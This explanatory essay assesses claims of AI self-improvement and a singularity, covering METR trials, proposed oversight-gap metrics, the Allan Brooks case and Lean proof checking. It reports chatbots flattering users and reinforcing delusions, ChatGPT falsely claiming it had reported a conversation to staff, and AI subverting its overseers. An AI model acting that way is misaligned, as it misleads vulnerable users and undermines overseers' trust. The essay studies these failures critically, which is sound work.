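OpenAI published such a figure in September 2026. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff. The staff were also running more experiments and giving the agents more complex tasks.

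The figure measures running time, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends the day finding a better training method. If a day of agent time is worth a tenth of a researcher's day, 3.1 agent-days add 31 per cent to total research labour; if the two are worth the same, the total becomes about four times as large. OpenAI pointed out that it had more computing power than before and that people still steered the work. The figure therefore shows that researchers use agents heavily, but it can't be used to calculate the returns ratio on which an explosion depends.

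A randomised trial avoids the problem of valuing an agent's time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers listed jobs that needed doing on software they knew well. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each of 246 jobs. Jobs took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 per cent.

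That mistake matters for Altman's evidence, since his essay relies on scientists' own reports that they are two or three times as productive. Some of them may well be right, because the trial covered only coding on familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. But if experienced people can believe they are faster when they are slower, self-reports are a poor way to detect a takeoff.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools in late 2025. Developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. By then, some developers were unwilling to do certain tasks without AI, so they kept those tasks out of the trial. This probably made the benefit look smaller than it was, and it makes a fair comparison group harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

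Trials like these also measure how long one person takes to do one task, so they can't capture the output of a researcher who leaves twenty agents running overnight. Faster coding also may not speed up AI progress by the same amount. METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, addresses progress more directly, but it can't cleanly separate AI's contribution from that of extra computing power.

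### Why the same data leave experts divided

In July 2025 CSET brought together researchers from AI companies, universities, government and civil society for a day and a half to discuss AI that builds AI. They agreed that companies were using their own models heavily. One successful researcher said that AI could do in 30 minutes some well-chosen tasks that would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company described using AI to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made alone.

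Participants with strong views on what would follow mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards full automation and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. CSET concluded that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

CSET's division of AI research into engineering and science helps to show how people can draw different conclusions from the same report without misreading it. Engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running, while scientists think of hypotheses, choose among them and interpret surprising results. Suppose a company reports that AI now does all the engineering, which used to take half of everyone's time. Someone who thinks the scientists' work is just a harder version of engineering will conclude that the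 automation of research is half done, while someone who thinks good judgement about experiments is the bottleneck will expect research to go at most twice as fast and then stay at that speed.

Klainerman belongs to the second group. He accepts that AI systems already improve parts of themselves. One of his examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the changes. He compares such systems to chemists' attempts to build a living cell, which have produced many of the components but never got them to sustain one another. For him, the singularity requires a system that keeps improving when given only computing resources, power and data, without anyone redesigning it.

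That is a clear criterion, and no public evidence shows that any system meets it. He also predicts that major improvements needing new ideas will remain human work for the foreseeable future, but this claim has less support. He asks what measurable objective could have led a machine from Newton's physics to Einstein's. That is a good question, but an intelligence explosion might not need advances that profound, since many ordinary improvements could also add up quickly.

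Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent developer, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

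These numbers can't represent the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and 14 per cent took part. People who write about an idea usually take it more seriously than others do. Company researchers may differ from university researchers because they have inside knowledge, or because believers tend to join the companies.

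Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use, partly because selling them would also speed up rivals. Outsiders would then see the evidence late, if at all, and CSET warns that research could accelerate in secret and take them by surprise. Even an observer with perfect information might get little warning, as the mathematical models showed.

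### Fourteen proposed metrics

The best response to missing data is to decide what companies should record, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. The paper argues that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering, neglect other parts of research such as choosing which ideas to pursue, and give little information about the consequences of automation.

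Several of the metrics would show how far AI has replaced people. Companies could record how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and what share of the research budget goes on computers instead of staff. No single metric is reliable on its own. The budget share, for example, would rise if a company bought more chips, even if AI did no research. The rise would be stronger evidence of replacement if the number of researchers fell at the same time and the remaining ones spent most of their day checking AI's work.

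Other metrics cover control, which is part of many definitions of the singularity but is rarely measured. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, or narrow it by freeing researchers' time and providing better monitoring tools. To track the gap, companies would record how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how many of its errors human reviewers miss, and how often AI systems try to subvert the people in charge. A rise in both of the first two would be a warning sign.

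This comes closer to an operational definition of change too fast to control than anything in the public statements. But Chan and colleagues don't propose a level at which control would count as lost, and companies would have to give some of the figures to governments in confidence. They suggest publishing industry-wide averages, which would protect trade secrets but could hide a company far ahead of the rest.

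### Which of the claims hold up

The evidence supports a modest form of Altman's June 2025 claim, that AI speeds up the work of building AI. The size of the speedup remains uncertain, but AI's contribution has grown since he wrote. Early self-improvement of this kind is compatible with both an explosion and a plateau, so calling it a takeoff assumes an answer to the disputed question. The essay also forecast systems that "can figure out novel insights" in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks, perhaps in 2027. AI's mathematical proofs alone are enough to confirm the first forecast.

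Musk's claim in November that superintelligence had arrived is wrong if superintelligence means greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains. AI far exceeds most people in some fields, including much of mathematics and programming, but the freelance projects and the ARC-AGI results show large gaps elsewhere. These gaps are closing quickly, and the claim could become true in a few years.

Many forecasters underestimated AI, but a simple trend line predicted its progress fairly well, which weakens the claim that AI has outrun prediction. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. Extrapolating from there with the *AI 2027* forecasters' doubling time of 4.5 months gives about 22 hours for November 2026, and the best models reached 27 on METR's new tasks. According to Sanders, Altman said in December that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, but in the same interview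 he called the trend in AI's ability to invent things "certain" and predicted an end to the common cold.

A transformed society would show in the economic statistics, which so far look ordinary. Altman told the podcast that AI is "massively deflationary", so GDP may fall while people's lives improve. Falling prices alone would not lower real GDP, because statisticians adjust it for price changes. But they miss many improvements in quality and most things people get for free, so he could be partly right. If so, he would need to name another measure that should rise, such as healthy life expectancy or hours of free time, and say by how much.

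It is still unclear whether AI's improvement has become self-sustaining, and public benchmarks can't settle the question because scores rise whether people or machines do the research. A company could test it by holding its computing power fixed, withdrawing its researchers from one line of work for several rounds of improvement, and publishing how much each round gained and how long it took. If the gains shrank or the work stalled until the researchers came back, the takeoff would not yet have started in Good's sense, but if the rounds kept getting faster without them, the "eve" Altman described would have ended.

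## Grand theories written with chatbots

Musk and Altman announced a new regime in short posts and interviews. Since 2025, many people without a public platform have made larger claims at much greater length, often with a chatbot's help. Their papers and posts announce new laws of reality, theories of consciousness or the order that will follow the singularity. They usually combine several fields, coin their own terms and include equations. A post on the forum LessWrong by eggsyntax (2025), *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, lists words that keep turning up in them, including "recursive", "fractal", "emergent" and "coherence". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

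Nobody knows how many of these theories exist. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues reviewed 17 press reports of psychosis linked to chatbots (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Some of the people described in the reports believed they were uncovering a hidden truth about reality. But journalists pick dramatic cases, and most people who work out a speculative theory with a chatbot are presumably not ill.

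### Allan Brooks and chronoarithmics

The case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, is one of the best documented. The New York Times reported it on 8 August 2025, and the OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry on it, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) quotes his conversation with ChatGPT at length.

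On 6 May 2025, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about it. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He then suggested that numbers might change over time and gain new properties. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT had told him he was saying what some of the most advanced thinkers were "only beginning to whisper". When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." According to Futurism, he asked for its honest opinion of his ideas more than 50 times.

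Brooks and ChatGPT called the theory "chronoarithmics". Brooks had not finished high school and could not program, so ChatGPT guided him through running code he did not understand. It then told him they had broken modern encryption and urged him to warn governments. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions, and he messaged cryptographers across North America. One of them sent him puzzles to crack and then stopped replying. ChatGPT wrote that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable", and Brooks began checking the street through his curtains. He was spending more than ten hours a day on the conversation and barely eating. ChatGPT later claimed to have decoded a radio signal from space.

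Brooks twice took the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini. The first time his prompts were leading, and Gemini replied that if chronoarithmics worked, he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new chat, described the discovery neutrally as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the odds that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he pasted each chatbot's replies into his chat with the other, until ChatGPT wrote that none of it was real.

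ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to staff at OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, knew that it had no such function, and OpenAI confirmed this. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes Adler's analysis of the whole log. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. He now works for a support group for people with similar experiences (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI called his experience "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

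Brooks kept asking whether the claims were true, but he mostly asked the system that had made them. The two Gemini checks also show that a second chatbot's answer is not independent if the question already contains the answer. A friend with no expertise could have tested the encryption claim more easily by encrypting a sentence with standard software, keeping the key and asking Brooks to read it.

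### Why chatbots write such theories

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. Brooks's conversation began about a week later, so withdrawing the update evidently did not solve the problem. Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages and found unwavering agreement in 86 per cent of ChatGPT's messages.

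*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the users or their ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages and summarised what the user had said in 36.3 per cent, often doing both in the same message. A user would make a loose remark, and the chatbot would restate it in stronger terms, extend it and call it important, which gave the user a more impressive idea to develop.

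The study can't show how unusual this is, because it has no comparison group of ordinary users and its 19 participants are not a representative sample. Another language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 78 per cent of a test sample. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, now an old model, although GPT-5's replies in these logs were also flattering.

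Equations and technical notation make the agreement more convincing. Chatbots have learned the form of scientific writing from papers, and they can supply an equation or a table of results for nearly any idea. Competent notation used to be some evidence that the author had spent years studying the subject, but it is much weaker evidence now that a chatbot can produce it in seconds. This explanation rests on individual cases, not measurements. Milton describes another man who came to believe that he was close to a unified theory of physics. He hired programmers to build on his work, and they found only meaningless fragments of code.

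Long conversations make the problem worse. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after twenty messages that treat a theory as true, another that agrees fits better than a sudden denial. In April 2025, ChatGPT also gained access to details from users' earlier chats, so those chats could influence even a new one. In Moore and colleagues' data, messages that ascribed grand significance tended to be followed by longer stretches of conversation. This is only a correlation, so praise may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may attract more praise.

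### Advice for authors

The LessWrong post is for people who think they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot. In a kind tone, it says that many smart people have fallen into this trap, and it proposes three steps.

The first step is to show a written summary to a leading AI model that has no memory of the earlier conversations. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. The suggested prompt leaves out whose work it is, because models are more likely to praise the user's own work. It also asks the model to assign probabilities to several hypotheses about the project. If the verdict is critical, the author should not take it back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

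The second step is to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis and publish what it predicts about an experiment before running it. The author should look for predictions that other theories don't make. This step doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics. The last step is to write the shortest and clearest version possible, explain why the result matters in only one sentence, and ask politely for feedback.

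A commenter under the post objected that science has no fixed set of requirements, since scientists also collect observations without a hypothesis, build equipment and explain results that others have already found. The commenter preferred to ask whether authors know the state of the art in their field and have worked hard to make their idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but worried that people who had been fooled would seize on any exception. The commenter is right about science in general, but the stricter rule seems better for this audience. It takes a careful author some time, whereas a loose rule would have let Brooks continue.

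### Judging by style

Scientists can't read everything that strangers send them. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a study of more than two million preprints that linked using language models to posting up to 60 per cent more manuscripts. Readers therefore look for warning signs. The best-known list is the humorous "crackpot index" that the mathematical physicist John Baez published in the 1990s, which gives points for habits such as writing in capital letters and comparing oneself to Einstein. The item worth keeping concerns a theory's content. It gives 50 points, one of the heaviest penalties, for claiming a revolutionary theory without any concrete, testable prediction.

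Stylistic warning signs can save a reader time, but they don't show whether a theory is right. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 manuscripts are sound and a reader rejects any manuscript with the usual signs, which appear in 90 per cent of the unsound manuscripts and 20 per cent of the sound ones. The second row of the table covers the case in which authors start asking chatbots for a sober tone, so only 30 per cent of the unsound manuscripts still have the signs.

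| | Sound manuscripts accepted | Unsound manuscripts accepted | Share of accepted that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in 90% of unsound manuscripts | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7.5% |
| Signs in 30% of unsound manuscripts | 8 of 10 | 693 of 990 | 1.1% |

In the first case the filter is useful, although it rejects two sound papers and most of those it passes are still wrong. In the second it does almost nothing, because the share of sound papers barely rises from the original 1 per cent. The numbers are invented, but any sign that a chatbot can remove on request will lose its value in this way.

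Style is also a poor guide to who wrote a text. In *The Age of Superintelligence*, Ishizaki and Sugiyama predict that safe superintelligence will turn capitalism into a "broken communism", in which those who own the superintelligence rule everyone else. The paper has a coined term, a formula and a forecast for the whole world, but Ishizaki and Sugiyama, who work at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, state that they wrote it themselves and used AI only for translation.

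Under the paper's formula, superintelligence exists when, for every cognitive test, some AI model scores at least as well as people. This is clearer than most definitions, but it would count merely equalling people on every test, whereas the word usually means greatly exceeding them. The political forecast doesn't follow from the formula. It depends on a separate assumption that the owners would keep the technology from everyone else, which historians or economists could dispute without any mathematics.

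Tipler's Omega Point theory would also pass many tests of style, since a qualified physicist wrote it and gave numerical predictions. According to an addendum to the LessWrong post, using an AI model is no reason by itself to dismiss an idea.

### Correct mathematics from AI

AI systems produced correct and surprising mathematics in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems set by experts. At least five were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, but experts found a mistake in another that OpenAI had been confident about. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The programmer plby then posted a computer-checked version of the proof in *Erdos90*.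 In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results and put the total cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000.

OpenAI made the largest release on 6 October, publishing 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model made progress on roughly 9 per cent of the problems. People who write grand theories with chatbots rarely report how many of their ideas failed.

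OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One day is too short to estimate the error rate. Li and colleagues note that the repository's maintainers warn of possible problems in results that no computer has checked.

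Still, unlike chronoarithmics, the three withdrawn manuscripts were precise enough for a single wrong sign to invalidate them, and OpenAI publicly recorded the failure. If a theory's symbols have no definite meaning, nobody can tell whether a sign is wrong.

Even a correct proof may leave much to do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "The beginning, not the completion". When OpenAI published further results on 26 October, it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

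### What the proof checker Lean verifies

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they were. If someone had written out the faulty argument in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

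A reader still has to check for gaps that Lean permits. The word "sorry" in a Lean file marks an unproved step, and authors can also add their own axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* checked OpenAI's August release for both and found that the main files contained no "sorry" and used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches its title. As noze points out, a mistake here gives no error message and leaves a theorem that is "true and off target". For example, Lean's subtraction of counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without anyone noticing. Such mistakes are common enough that Google DeepMind invites corrections to its collection of formally stated open problems, according to Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*.

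Announcements can also claim more than the theorem proves. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published version made a narrower claim than the announcement. The theorem concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force, and Li and colleagues point out that it does not settle the case without such a force.

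Lean also cannot check whether a theorem applies to the world. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules, so no river will reach infinite speed. The proof is about the equations, and only experiments can show where they stop describing water. Similarly, someone could define "reality coherence" in Lean as one number divided by another and prove that it rises when the first number rises. Lean would correctly certify the proof, but the proof would provide no evidence about reality.

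### A worked example: "reality coherence"

The following framework is invented, but it has the usual features of the genre.

> **The Coherence Transition.** A coherence field, Ω, holds reality together. As recursive intelligence spreads, Ω begins to respond to the intentions of observers:
>
> Ω = (I × C²)/(S + ħ)
>
> I is the total intelligence of the planet, C is collective consciousness, S is the entropy of civilisation and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. When Ω exceeds 1, humanity enters the Post-Linear Regime, in which cause and effect become mutually recursive. The rise of AI, growing reports of meaningful coincidences and the instability of world politics confirm that the threshold is near. People with low coherence will not perceive the transition.

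The formula adds the Planck constant to entropy, but the two have different units. The constant is measured in energy multiplied by time, so adding it to entropy is like adding a distance to a temperature. It is also so small (about 10⁻³⁴ in standard units) that it would not noticeably change the answer. It seems to be included only because it comes from quantum physics.

The threshold of 1 is meaningless without specified units for the other quantities, because a change of units can move Ω from one side of it to the other. Suppose I is the sum of everybody's IQ, or about 8 × 10¹¹, and C is 0.5. The top of the fraction is then 2 × 10¹¹. If S is the amount of data the world stores, taken here as 200 zettabytes, Ω is a billion, far above the threshold. But 200 zettabytes is 1.6 × 10²⁴ bits, and with S in bits, Ω is about one eight-trillionth, far below it.

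These choices were arbitrary because the framework does not define its terms. "Collective consciousness" could mean the number of people awake, how much they agree or something else, and nothing explains why the equation squares it. "Mutually recursive" cause and effect is no clearer, since the text does not describe anything a person in the new regime would see.

None of the data measures a term in the equation, and one item, political instability, counts against it. Instability would presumably raise the entropy of civilisation, S. Because S is in the denominator, this would lower Ω and move the threshold further away.

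The framework gives no dates or expected values. Its last sentence also implies that anyone who sees no transition must have low coherence, so failing to see one can't count against the framework. All the evidence has ordinary explanations. Companies released better AI, politics is often unstable, and people notice more coincidences once someone tells them to look. The framework would need to predict something that these explanations don't.

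One of its claims can be rewritten so that it could fail. If Ω responds to the intentions of observers, people should be able to influence a random physical process. The new version might read:

> By 31 December 2027, volunteers will try to influence an electronic random-number generator that produces ones and zeros. At least 50.4 per cent of 1 million results will match the digit they were trying for.

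If only chance is at work, the success rate should be 50 per cent. With a million results, the typical random error is 0.05 percentage points, so a dividing line at 50.2 per cent is four such errors from both 50 per cent and the theory's 50.4 per cent. The chance of a result landing on the wrong side of the line is about 1 in 30,000, whichever rate is true. Before each run, a second generator should decide whether the volunteers try for ones or zeros, so that a faulty device can't produce a false success. The author must also agree beforehand to count every run, whatever the volunteers' supposed coherence.

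The new claim is much smaller than the old one and would probably fail when tested. Parapsychologists have run similar experiments for decades without finding an effect that other laboratories could reliably reproduce. If the volunteers scored above 50.2 per cent and a second laboratory got the same result, physicists would have something to explain, but they would still have no reason to believe in a Post-Linear Regime.
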